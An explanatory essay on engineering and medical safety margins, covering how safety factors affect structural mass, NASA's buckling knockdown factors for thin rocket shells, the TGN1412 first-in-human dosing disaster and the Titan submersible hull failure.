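How much weight a larger safety factor adds depends on how the part would fail. The strength of a rod that would snap under tension is proportional to its cross-sectional area, so raising the factor from 1.4 to 2.0 makes the rod 2.0/1.4, or about 1.43, times as heavy.

Preventing buckling takes less added mass. A solid column's resistance to bending, I in the earlier buckling formula, grows with the square of its cross-sectional area if the shape stays the same. Doubling the area quadruples the buckling load, so the column's mass has to grow only with the square root of the safety factor. When a load pushes along the edges of a flat plate, the buckling load grows with the cube of the thickness, so the mass has to grow only with the cube root of the factor.

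The table gives the increase in mass compared with a factor of 1.4, for a part whose load, length and width stay the same:

| Part | Mass grows with | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 2.6 | Factor of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod that would snap | the factor | 43% | 86% | 186% |
| Solid column that would buckle | its square root | 20% | 36% | 69% |
| Flat plate that would buckle | its cube root | 13% | 23% | 42% |

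Thin curved shells such as rocket tanks need a separate penalty for buckling in addition to the safety factor.

A complete spacecraft may gain more or less mass than these figures suggest. During launch, part of the load comes from accelerating the structure's own mass, so heavier parts increase the load they carry. But a larger factor may add no mass to parts that are already thicker than strength requires, either for stiffness or because thinner metal would be hard to make and handle. The fighter's structure gained 6.6% from a 25% larger factor, slightly less than the 8% that the cube-root rule gives for plates.

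### When skipping the test saves money

Thomas built a method for choosing the combination of safety factor and testing with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of possible failures, and applied it to parts of the Saturn V moon rocket and the space shuttle. A very high safety factor can make a test unnecessary but adds weight, while a larger test programme can make a lower factor safe. The best choice depended on the value of saving weight, the cost of failure and the cost of testing.

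A no-test option makes more sense for a single satellite than for an airliner, partly because extra mass adds costs for every copy, while one strength test covers the whole design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a larger safety factor adds 100 kilograms to a structure, each kilogram costs $10,000 to launch, and a strength test costs $5 million. For a single flight, the extra mass costs $1 million, so skipping the test saves $4 million. If the agency launches 20 copies, the extra mass costs $20 million, so testing the design once is $15 million cheaper.

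Skipping the test can cost more than it saves once the risk of failure is included. If losing the single spacecraft would cost $500 million, this happens when skipping the test raises the chance of failure by more than 0.8 percentage points.

Past tests give reason to take that risk seriously. Thomas cites three studies, including an earlier one of his own, in which 32% to 65% of large test structures failed in some way below their predicted failure load. In Jablecki's study, about half of the aircraft components failed below the ultimate load they were meant to carry. The engineers had used the best calculations available to them, but the tests still exposed many errors.

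But these figures count every failure below the predicted load, so they do not show how often an untested structure would fail in flight. A structure that breaks at 1.3 times the limit load instead of 1.4 counts as a test failure, although it would survive any expected load. A structure designed with a factor of 2.0 would break at the limit load only if it were less than half as strong as calculated. The decision to skip a test depends on how often errors that large occur.

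Thomas had no measured strengths for structures designed without tests, so he used questionnaires to get estimates from aerospace experts. He first tried the method on a question whose answers he could compare with test data. That check makes the estimates more credible, but they remain opinions about rare, large errors. The analyses those experts knew are also half a century old. Modern computer models can calculate stresses in far more detail, which should reduce some errors, but they still depend on the loads and connections engineers enter.

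## Rocket shells: a penalty factor drawn from past tests

Most of a rocket's body is a thin-walled cylinder, squeezed between the thrust of the engines below and the weight above. The standard theory of buckling can overstate the strength of such a cylinder several times over. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that some cylinders in early tests buckled at only 10% of the theoretical load. A safety factor of 1.4 cannot make up for an error that large. Engineers therefore multiply the theoretical load by a knockdown factor, a number below one taken from tests, and apply the safety factor as well.

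### Why thin cylinders buckle early

A flat plate bulges gradually when it buckles and can usually carry more load afterwards. A cylinder's curved wall is stiffer because it cannot bend inwards without stretching or squeezing the metal. But once a dent has formed, the wall can fold into diamond-shaped facets with much less stretching. The folded wall carries far less load, so the cylinder collapses suddenly.

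In 1941 Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-Shen Tsien showed that these folded shapes can exist at loads well below the theoretical buckling load. A small irregularity can tip the cylinder into one of them early. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out mathematically how sensitive the cylinder is. For evenly spaced ripples around the wall, at the most damaging spacing, his result is approximately

(1 − λ)² = 2.5 λδ

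where δ is the height of the ripples divided by the wall thickness, and λ is the fraction of the theoretical load that the cylinder can still carry. Ripples one-tenth as high as the wall is thick reduce λ to about 0.61, and ripples as high as the wall is thick reduce it to about 0.24.

In theory, an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 2 metres and a wall 4 millimetres thick buckles at a stress of 0.605Et/r, where E is the stiffness of the metal, t the wall thickness and r the radius. With a stiffness of 70,000 newtons per square millimetre, the cylinder should carry about 430 tonnes. Ripples only 0.4 millimetres high could reduce that to about 260 tonnes.

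Real dents are less regular than these ripples, and other imperfections matter too. For instance, the load may press unevenly on the rim, or the end rings may bend the wall slightly before it buckles. Even cylinders one researcher built to the same design buckled at quite different loads.

### A curve beneath the old tests

By 1950 researchers understood why dents mattered, but they did not have the computers to calculate the effect for a particular shell. Designers also had no way of knowing which dents a rocket would have before anyone built it. In 1965 NASA published a design guide known as SP-8007, which it revised in 1968. The guide compared the theory with about 200 compression tests from 1928 to 1960, on cylinders of aluminium, steel and plastic film. Its authors drew a curve near the bottom of the scattered results:

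γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(r/t)/16

Here γ is the knockdown factor. For a radius 500 times the wall thickness, φ is 1.40 and γ is 0.32. For a radius 1,000 times the thickness, φ is 1.98 and γ is 0.22. A similar curve from 145 other tests covers cylinders that bend, which are less sensitive to dents:

| Radius divided by wall thickness | Knockdown factor in compression | Knockdown factor in bending |
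|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The 4-millimetre cylinder has a ratio of 500, so the curve cuts its calculated strength from 430 tonnes to 140. After applying a safety factor of 1.4, designers could allow an expected load of only 100 tonnes. With the theory and the safety factor alone, they would have allowed about 310 tonnes, and the cylinder might have collapsed at less than half of that.

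The knockdown factor worked without anyone having to identify each cause of early buckling, because the test cylinders had dents, uneven loads and imperfect supports, and their results already included the combined effect. Such results are a much better basis for a margin than a round number chosen by judgement. A factor derived this way can also cover a failure mode nobody has listed, if that mode was present in the tests, which partly answers Fauriat's objection that a factor cannot do so.

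Past use supports the method. NASA reports that designers successfully used its recommendations for the space shuttle's boosters and external tank, and for the Space Launch System, its current heavy rocket.

But the margin makes a well-made shell heavier than it needs to be. Recent high-precision tests often reach 70% to 90% of the theoretical load, partly because manufacturers now control wall shape more closely. For a plain cylinder of fixed radius, the theoretical buckling load grows with the square of the wall thickness. If the 4-millimetre cylinder could safely use a factor of 0.7 instead of 0.32, a wall about a third thinner could carry the same load, provided the new factor still held for the thinner wall.

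### Shells unlike the ones in the tests

The curve describes plain metal cylinders with lengths between 0.5 and 5 times the radius. Many modern rockets instead have ribs machined into the wall, which make the shell stiffer and usually less sensitive to dents. The 1968 guide recommended a factor of 0.75 for shells with closely spaced ribs, while another NASA report from the same period recommended 0.65.

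Mark Hilburger, who led NASA's later work on these factors, traced the difference to the choice of tests. In *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*, he noted that each factor was a lower limit to its own set of results, and that the two publications even shared an author. He recommended excluding two of the test reports because they were so poorly documented. One gave buckling loads about 20% below those from similar cylinders, with no explanation.

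Excluding those reports would hardly change a limit set below all the other results. According to Hilburger's summary, the lowest results in them were 0.68 and 0.70 of the theoretical load, but two other reports also contained results as low as 0.70. The stronger reason to doubt the old factors is that the test cylinders differed from modern ones. Most of the designs had ribs attached with rivets or bolts, whereas manufacturers now machine the ribs and wall from one piece of metal.

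Some of the old results could also produce a factor that is not conservative enough. In certain tests, the skin buckled between the ribs before the whole cylinder gave way. Hilburger thought those buckles might have made the cylinder less sensitive to its original dents. A factor from such tests could be unsafe for a cylinder whose skin stays smooth until the whole cylinder collapses.

Composite shells have even less evidence behind them. NASA relied on tests of only 12 cylinders to adapt its curve to plain shells made of layers or wound fibres. Even if all 12 had been stronger than the curve predicted, up to 22% of such cylinders could still be weaker than predicted, at the 95% confidence level. The tests also covered only a few of the many ways to arrange the fibres. Changing the order of the layers can double a composite cylinder's buckling load, while gaps between strips of material can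 reduce it by 2% to 11%.

In October 2016 NASA added a caution to the standard that sets its general safety factors, warning that the "universal" knockdown factor of 0.65 may be too high for some composite shells outside the scope of SP-8007. The change followed a technical bulletin from the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which independently reviews the agency's projects. The same factor could therefore make a well-made metal shell heavier than necessary and leave a composite one too weak.

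Adding material does not reliably solve the problem either. When designers cut an access hole in a cylinder, they usually thicken the wall around it. NASA warns that a very thick patch can make the wall buckle beside it, where the stiffness changes abruptly. As with the stronger beam steel at Northridge, strengthening one part can move the failure to an adjacent part.

### Replacing the old tests with measured dents

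The Engineering and Safety Center set up the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project in 2007 to develop less conservative factors for modern rockets. Its engineers tested cylinders 8 feet in diameter and full-size ones 27.5 feet across, about as wide as the shuttle's external tank. In March 2011, they compressed a full-size aluminium-lithium cylinder until it failed under almost a million pounds (about 450 tonnes).

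The project used these few tests, unlike the old ones, to check detailed computer models. It then used the models to calculate factors for similar designs, instead of building hundreds of cylinders and drawing a new curve beneath the results.

Engineers scan a real shell's surface before modeling it. In one large cylinder welded together from eight curved panels, the wall dipped inwards at the welds by about 0.9 inches, about ten times the 0.09-inch thickness of the skin between the ribs. Cylinders made by the same process tend to have similar patterns of dents, so measurements of existing cylinders can help predict the shape of a new one.

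The engineers can then split the knockdown factor into two parts. One compares a detailed model of a perfect shell, including ribs and welds, with the simple theory. The other compares a shell with realistic dents with the perfect one. If the first ratio is 0.90 and the second is 0.80, the overall factor is 0.72. Designers who have a detailed model that includes the welds need only the second ratio. With the old method, they usually applied the whole factor to such a model, which counted the effect of the welds twice.

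When the dents are unknown, an analyst can push a small dimple into the modeled wall before applying the main load. A deeper dimple lowers the buckling load, but beyond a certain depth the load falls little further. Hilburger treats the load at that depth as a reasonable estimate of the lowest load at which the shell might buckle.

Hilburger (2018), in *On the Development of Shell Buckling Knockdown Factors*, applied the approach to ribbed metal cylinders 27.5 feet across, welded from eight panels. In a trial design, a simple calculation, a detailed model of a perfect shell and a model with measured dents gave design loads within 4% of each other after he applied the appropriate factors. This agreement shows that the factors are consistent with the most detailed model. Evidence that this model matches reality comes from the crushing tests, in which NASA says good models routinely predict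 loads to within 5%.

In a 2012 overview, Hilburger promised "significant" mass savings but gave no figure. By a rough calculation, if a ribbed shell could use a factor of 0.80 instead of 0.65, and designers thinned the skin and shortened the ribs in proportion, its wall would be about 10% lighter. Engineers had already used a similar approach on the shuttle boosters, modelling the measured shape of the casings and checking the model against a full-scale buckling test. This allowed lighter casings than the old factor would have and raised the wind speed that the shuttle could safely withstand on the launch pad.

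A less severe factor can remove protection that nobody meant it to provide. Hilburger listed this as a risk early in the project, because the old factors might also have compensated for local buckling, uneven loads or other effects that designers had not calculated. The project therefore studied those effects separately.

The 2020 revision of SP-8007 lets designers still use the old curve early in a project, or when buckling does not determine the weight. They can also use an intermediate method based on Koiter's theory, or calculate a factor with detailed models, if tests have validated the models and the assumed dents are at least as bad as the dents designers expect. For ribbed shells, the revision lowered the standard factor from 0.75 to 0.65, so designers who want a higher factor now have to justify it.

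For composites, it keeps the adapted metal curve. Many more tests were available by 2020, and they generally gave higher buckling loads, but NASA found that composite shells varied too much for a new general rule. By then the project had moved on to composite cylinders. *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* describes a December 2017 test of a cylinder with a light core between two composite skins.

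Kwapien (2026), in a thesis at TU Delft, reports that designers of metal propellant tanks still rely on factors from older structures or from tests without internal pressure. Pressure inside a tank helps hold the wall in shape, so those factors can make the tank heavier than necessary. NASA's rules let designers multiply the crushing load by the safety factor, but not the pressure that helps resist it. A tower's weight is treated the same way when it helps the tower resist wind.

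A factor based on the dents in a smaller cylinder may also overestimate the strength of a larger one, even if the material and construction method are the same. In *Effects of Shell-Buckling Knockdown Factors in Large Cylindrical Shells*, Hrinda studied designs 33 feet across and noted that manufacturers find it harder to meet their tolerances as the diameter grows.

### Why the most efficient design can be the most sensitive

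A ribbed shell can buckle as a whole, or its skin can buckle between the ribs. If the skin could carry twice the load at which the whole shell buckles, a designer might thin the skin and use the metal saved to make the ribs deeper. In theory, the lightest design is therefore often the one in which both kinds of buckling happen at the same load.

Koiter and the British researchers J. M. T. Thompson and Giles Hunt warned that this kind of optimisation can make a structure much more sensitive to imperfections. Ripples in the skin reduce its stiffness before it buckles. The whole structure then bends more easily, and the bending puts more load on part of the skin, which reduces its stiffness further. If the buckling loads of the skin and the whole structure are far apart, the structure fails in one way before the other has much effect.

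A thin-walled square column shows the size of the effect. The following figures come from a simplified version of a model that the Dutch engineer van der Neut developed in the 1960s. Every column has the same length and amount of metal, so a wider one has thinner walls. It resists bending better, but its walls buckle more easily. The walls have ripples one-tenth as high as the wall is thick, and the column is otherwise straight. Loads are scaled so that 100 is the most any perfect column could carry.

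| Width compared with the theoretical best | Load at which the whole column buckles, divided by the load at which its walls buckle | Strength if perfect | Strength with ripples | Knockdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 100 | 78 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 91 | 80 | 0.89 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 79 | 76 | 0.96 |

In theory, the widest column is 26% stronger than the narrowest. With ripples, it is only about 3% stronger, and the column of middle width is slightly stronger than both.

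The table also supports a reply to the warning, because matching the two buckling loads did not produce a weak column, and the best column differed only slightly in width. Designers would make a mistake if they optimised the strength of a perfect column and assumed that a real one keeps the same fraction of that strength. They can avoid this by including realistic dents in the calculation from the start.

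Research on composite shells is similarly mixed. NASA cites work by Khot and Venkayya in which fibre arrangements that raised the theoretical buckling load also made the cylinders more sensitive to imperfections. But it adds that designers can choose arrangements that raise the load and reduce the sensitivity, so the outcome depends on what they optimise for.

One of the two test reports that Hilburger wanted to exclude may contain an example of the problem. It covered cylinders with a diagonal grid of ribs, whose skin buckled first in some tests even though the designers had calculated a 40% margin against this. Hilburger noted that the buckles predicted for the whole cylinder were about as long as the spacing between the ribs, so the two kinds of buckling could have triggered each other. The report gives too little detail to tell whether they did. If they did, the low results are a warning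 about closely matched designs, and leaving them out would make the remaining data look safer than they should.

A knockdown factor from tests of ordinary designs can therefore be too generous for a highly optimised one. If engineers had tested only columns like the narrowest in the table and adopted its factor of 0.96, they would expect the widest column to carry 96, but it would fail at 78. A safety factor of 1.4 would really be about 1.15.

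A fixed factor also does not discourage this design. Multiplying every theoretical strength by 0.96 leaves their order unchanged, so a person or computer program searching for the strongest column would still choose the widest one, for which the factor is most wrong.

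## The TGN1412 drug trial: a 500-fold dose margin that failed

Toxicologists also set a safe level by reducing a test result, but they usually test on animals rather than people. They give groups of animals different doses of a substance and look for the highest dose at which the animals suffer no more harm than untreated animals do. This is the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL. They then divide it by one or more uncertainty factors to get a dose that should be safe for people.

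Clausen and Cantwell give a common version of the calculation for long-term exposure to a chemical:

acceptable dose = NOAEL / (A × H × S × D × M)

A covers differences between species, and H covers differences among people. Each is usually 10, which together gives Lehman and Fitzhugh's factor of 100. S applies when the animal study was much shorter than people's exposure will be, D covers gaps in the data, and M covers any other concerns the experts have. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) a day, the factor of 100 gives 0.5 mg/kg a day. If the study lasted only 90 days, a further factor of 5 would lower that to 0.1 mg/kg.

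Better knowledge can raise a factor as well as lower it. Clausen and Cantwell point out that if people turn out to be much more sensitive than rats to a substance, the factor A should be more than 10, even though researchers have become less uncertain.

### From monkeys to volunteers

For the first dose of a new drug in healthy volunteers, the FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) recommends converting the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL) in animals to an equivalent human dose and dividing that by at least 10. The conversion normally uses body surface area, because harmful doses tend to match better across species when scaled by surface area than by weight. For common laboratory monkeys, the dose in mg/kg is multiplied by 0.32. The FDA describes the factor of 10 as "historically accepted" and expects it to cover, among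 other things, greater sensitivity in humans, symptoms such as headaches that are hard to detect in animals, and unexpected toxic effects.

TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that attaches to a specific molecule. Its target was CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct the immune system. A T cell normally activates only when it receives signals through both its main receptor and CD28, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. The drug's developer, TeGenero, hoped it would multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and so treat diseases in which the immune system attacks the body, such as rheumatoid arthritis.

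*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reviews the animal tests. Researchers chose rhesus and cynomolgus monkeys because the antibody bound to their CD28 about as well as to the human version. At doses from 5 to 50 mg/kg, the monkeys' blood showed moderate rises in some cytokines, the signalling proteins that immune cells release, but the animals did not become ill. TeGenero set the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) at 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks.

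Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a set of slides from a British industry taskforce, shows how this figure relates to the dose in the trial:

| Step | Calculation | Dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose without harm in monkeys | | 50 |
| Equivalent human dose | multiply by 0.32 | 16 |
| Usual safety factor | divide by 10 | 1.6 |
| Further reduction | divide by 16 | 0.1 |

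The first human dose was therefore 160 times lower than the equivalent human dose and 500 times lower than the dose the monkeys had tolerated. The calculation was also more cautious than the FDA's guidance, which recommended converting by weight for large proteins injected into the blood. That would have left the human equivalent at 50 mg/kg and allowed a first dose of up to 5 mg/kg, 50 times what the volunteers received.

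### What happened to the six volunteers

The contract research company Parexel began the trial for TeGenero on 13 March 2006, in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six of the eight healthy men in the trial received the antibody and two received a placebo. Staff started the infusions at 8 a.m. and left 10 minutes between men. Each infusion lasted three to six minutes.

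Five of the six men developed a severe headache, typically about an hour after their infusion, and all six had lower back pain within 95 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. The antibody had set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many cytokines that the inflammation damages the body's organs. Within eight hours, the median count of lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells, had fallen by 97%. By 12 to 16 hours after infusion, the men were critically ill with failing lungs and kidneys and abnormal blood clotting.

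The staff could not see this in time because the trial protocol sent the eight-hour blood samples to a laboratory elsewhere. Doctors at the hospital's public intensive care unit gave the men dialysis, help with breathing and drugs to suppress the immune system. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

### Why dividing by 500 made so little difference

An antibody acts by occupying receptors, and once it has occupied nearly all of them, a higher dose adds little. The share it occupies is approximately

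C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the antibody in the blood plasma and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. Sims gives K as 1.88 nanomoles per litre. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg puts 7 milligrams into a 70-kilogram man, which produces a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre in 2.5 litres of plasma. The same formula gives these results for other doses:

| Dose in a 70 kg man (mg/kg) | Reduction from the monkey dose | Receptors occupied |
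|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | more than 99.9% |
| 1.6 | about 30-fold | 99% |
| 0.1 | 500-fold | 91% |
| 0.01 | 5,000-fold | 50% |
| 0.001 | 50,000-fold | 9% |

The 500-fold reduction therefore lowered occupancy by only about a tenth. To keep occupancy below 10%, the researchers would have had to divide the monkey dose by almost 50,000, and the monkey data gave them no reason to use a factor that large.

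The monkeys' NOAEL was also a poor starting point for the calculation. It was the highest dose the researchers reported testing, 50 mg/kg, and not a step down from a dose they had found to be harmful. If they had tested 500 mg/kg and again seen no harm, the standard calculation would have allowed a first human dose ten times as high. The calculation therefore permits higher human doses of a drug when the animals respond to it less. The knockdown factors for rocket shells could cover unidentified causes of buckling because the test cylinders had buckled from those causes. The monkeys never had a cytokine storm, so no factor applied to their results could be expected to cover one.

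The similarity between monkey and human CD28 was real but misleading. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports the receptor's genetic sequence in 25 monkeys. The part outside the cell was identical to the human one in all of them, which rules out the slight difference between species that some scientists suspected after the trial. The antibody also bound to monkey and human T cells to a similar degree, but it did not trigger the rise in calcium inside the monkey cells that marks the start of activation.

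Researchers later found a likely reason. In people, experienced T cells called CD4+ effector memory cells carry CD28 and release large amounts of cytokines when TGN1412 activates them. These cells lack CD28 in the species TeGenero used for safety testing, so the antibody could not activate them. According to NIBSC, the British laboratory that investigated the drug, monkey studies would never have predicted the volunteers' reaction.

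Tests on human white blood cells could have revealed the danger, but Attarwala notes that TGN1412 had passed the conventional ones. After the trial, researchers fixed the antibody to a surface before adding the cells. The cells then multiplied and released cytokines much as they had in the volunteers.

### How the margin excused a second risk

A cytokine storm was a known risk. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes an immunologist who told the ethics committee, on TeGenero's notepaper, that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be completely excluded. The Academy of Medical Sciences had also warned in November 2005 that some drugs are so specific to a human target that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests.

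Experiments in rodents led TeGenero to expect the antibody to act mainly on regulatory T cells. That expectation was also open to doubt, because most T cells carry CD28. The Royal Statistical Society suggests that the failure to explain this surprising selectivity may have been the root cause of the disaster. The FDA's guidance already listed new targets and animals of limited relevance as reasons to use a safety factor above 10. TeGenero used a larger factor, but still applied it to the monkey result.

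Neither the medical assessor at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British drug regulator, nor the ethics committee questioned the plan to dose all eight men within two hours. The sixth man to receive the antibody got it at 9 a.m., by which time, according to Attarwala, the first was already showing symptoms. A two-hour gap between volunteers would almost certainly have limited the harm to one person, since every man who received the drug reacted within that time.

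The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* quotes a spokesperson for the regulator as saying the two-hour schedule had appeared reasonable "based on the large safety margin" between the human dose and the animal doses. The trial therefore relied on the same monkey result twice, to set the dose and to justify giving it to everyone at once. NASA's reviewers objected to similar double counting of evidence in spacecraft safety factors. Dosing one volunteer at a time would have helped even if the dose calculation was completely wrong, so the regulator should not have accepted the schedule on the basis of that calculation.

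### Starting from the smallest effect

The health secretary appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. Its final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The group had already proposed that researchers give the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and then wait long enough for any reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). Duff told reporters that with a lower dose, a slower infusion and a gap between volunteers, one person might still have reacted, but more mildly (NZ Herald).

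The lower dose would come from the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. Researchers estimate the smallest dose expected to have any effect in people, harmful or useful, and start there or below. Sims calculates it for TGN1412 in two ways. One aims for 10% receptor occupancy, which gives about 0.001 mg/kg. The other uses a laboratory experiment in which 0.1 micrograms per millilitre of the mouse antibody that TGN1412 came from made human T cells multiply. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 milligrams, or about 0.003 mg/kg.

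Sims recommends the lower figure, which would have made the first dose a hundredth of the one the volunteers received. The experiment with human T cells appeared in a journal in 2003, so TeGenero could have done at least the second calculation before the trial. Attarwala lists MABEL among the methods used to set the 0.1 mg/kg dose, but that is hard to reconcile with Sims's results, which are 30 to 100 times lower.

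MABEL depends on a laboratory test that shows the relevant effect. Researchers who applied it using only the human blood tests that TGN1412 passed could still have missed the danger. Different tests can also lead to very different doses. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* describes a drug that links T cells to brain tumour cells. The concentration that produced 20% of the drug's maximum effect on tumour-cell killing corresponded to a dose of 57 nanograms per kilogram, while the same calculation for T cell activation gave about 44,000 nanograms per kilogram. The developers used the most sensitive test. If they had run only the activation test, their starting dose would have been about 760 times higher.

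The acceptable level of effect depends on what the drug does. Sims suggests that an antibody that blocks a receptor may be safe at 90% occupancy, whereas one that stimulates CD28 should probably start below 10%. Sims writes that there is "no simple algorithm" for this choice.

A safe first dose also does not make later doses safe, since researchers have to raise the dose until the drug works. Raising the dose of TGN1412 from 0.001 to 0.01 mg/kg in one step would have increased receptor occupancy from 9% to 50%. Sims therefore recommends using results from each group of volunteers to choose the next dose, and perhaps splitting a dose over three days, with 10% given on the first.

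The European Medicines Agency published a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it in July 2017. NIBSC says its findings were pivotal in developing the new European rules. Researchers still divide an animal dose by 10 where they consider the animals a good guide. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b* reports a trial that followed both the 2017 guideline and the FDA's. Rats had tolerated 50 mg/kg a day; TeGenero's monkeys had also tolerated 50 mg/kg. The researchers converted the rat dose to 8.1 mg/kg for people, divided by 10 and started with about 50 milligrams per person. They used the rat dose because rats were the more sensitive species, as monkeys had tolerated an equivalent dose five times as high.

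A low first dose and a gap between volunteers don't help much against harm that takes months to appear. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. In an early trial, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage. In the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage and five died. Woodchucks infected with hepatitis B later showed similar harm, but only from about the twelfth week of treatment, so a longer animal study in the right species might have revealed the danger.

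### What a very low first dose costs

The FDA wants the first dose to be safe but also high enough for a trial to reach its objectives "reasonably rapidly", because each extra step takes time and volunteers. The TGN1412 trial planned four groups of eight volunteers. If it had started at 0.001 mg/kg and tripled the dose each time, it would have needed four more groups before reaching roughly the dose that the first group received. That would have doubled the number of volunteers and, if each group took two weeks, added about two months.

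In the Science Media Centre's *scientists comment on the Expert Scientific Group report on Northwick Park*, the head of the BioIndustry Association, which represents the British biotechnology industry, welcomed the recommendations but said the regulator would need enough money and staff to avoid delaying development.

Healthy volunteers lose nothing from a dose too small to have any effect, but such a dose can be a serious loss for cancer patients, who may join a trial because other treatments have failed. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports a first dose of 3 nanograms per kilogram for a cancer drug, about 33,000 times lower than the first dose of TGN1412. The MABEL calculation gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram, and the animal NOAEL divided by 10 gave 3.2. The two methods can therefore agree closely, probably when the animals respond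 to the drug much as people do.

Suppose the useful dose of such a drug is 1,000 times the first one. If researchers triple the dose at each step, the first seven groups of patients will receive too little to benefit. With three patients in each group, that is 21 people. Researchers can cut the number to seven by treating one patient at each of these low doses, though they then learn less about how patients differ. Larger steps would reach a useful dose sooner, but they are more likely to jump from a dose with almost no effect to one that causes a severe reaction.

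## The Titan submersible: a calculated safety factor for a hull no code covered

The American company OceanGate built the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on its way down to the wreck, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's chief executive.

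The passengers sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder 2.54 metres long and 1.68 metres across, with a wall 12.7 centimetres thick. A titanium ring glued to each end held a titanium dome. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, deep-diving submersibles usually have a steel or titanium sphere, the best shape for resisting pressure. A carbon-fibre cylinder is lighter and has more usable room, so OceanGate could carry five people and launch from a wider range of ships. The US Navy built a similar hull in 1988 for depths of about 6,100 metres, but it was an uncrewed scale model. The Canadian investigators knew of no other carbon-fibre hull that had taken people into the deep ocean.

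### What the rules covered

Since 1977, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers has published safety standards for pressure vessels that hold people. The 2012 edition, which OceanGate consulted, required a safety factor of at least 1.5. For a submersible, the safety factor is the depth at which the hull fails divided by the greatest depth at which it may operate.

Classification societies, which set standards for ships and inspect them, also have rules for submersibles. Their surveyors review the plans, watch critical tests and inspect the vessel regularly. The American Bureau of Shipping's rules cover hulls of metal or acrylic, and societies do not generally approve carbon fibre. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), notes that no recognised standard exists specifically for carbon-fibre submersible hulls. It lists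 nine other crewed submersibles that can dive to 4,000 metres or more, and all follow a classification society's rules or a military standard.

Codes also require tests. A 2019 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) requires every crewed hull with a working depth of up to 6,000 metres to undergo a pressure test at 1.25 times its maximum working pressure.

OceanGate wanted an acrylic window for the Titan in a shape the code didn't cover, flat on the inside and curved on the outside. The manufacturer rated it to only about 650 metres, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (the NTSB gives 1,000), and said it needed more testing. It recommended a window of standard shape, which it could certify for 4,000 metres. OceanGate declined the tests and the standard window to save money. Windows of the non-standard shape then survived 13 dives to the Titanic,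 and investigators blame the cylinder for the implosion. The low rating reflected how little evidence the manufacturer had, and the window may have been much stronger than its rating implied.

### Calculated depths and crushed models

OceanGate originally wanted a submersible that could dive to 6,000 metres with a safety factor of 2.25 and last 10,000 dives. It was willing to accept 3,000 metres, a safety factor of 1.5 and 1,000 dives. In 2015 a composites company calculated that the cylinder would implode at about 13,200 metres, which gives a safety factor of 2.2 at 6,000 metres and 3.4 at the depth of the Titanic.

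OceanGate then had models built at one-third scale and crushed them in a pressure tank. A model with the same proportions and material should fail at about the same depth as the full-size hull, because the stress in the wall depends on the ratio of diameter to thickness. The table compares the calculations with the tests:

| Evidence | Depth of failure (metres) | Safety factor at the Titanic |
|---|---|---|
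| Calculation for the first design | 13,200 | 3.4 |
| Crushed models of the first cylinder | 4,200 to 4,465 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Calculations for the second design | 7,500 to 11,000 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Crushed models of the second design | 2,800 to 3,300 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Full-size second hull in a test tank, 2021 | survived 4,200 | at least 1.09 |
| Full-size second hull, June 2023 | about 3,360 | 0.9 |

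The ranges partly reflect disagreements between the two investigations. For the second design, the NTSB reports that one model imploded at 2,800 metres and that OceanGate stopped the other test at 2,500 metres because the model was about to fail. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports failures at 3,000 and 3,300 metres. In both accounts, neither model reached the depth of the Titanic.

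Models of the first cylinder failed at about a third of the calculated depth, even though the analysts had applied knockdown factors. Those factors could not be expected to cover defects from a manufacturing method that nobody had tested in a hull like this.

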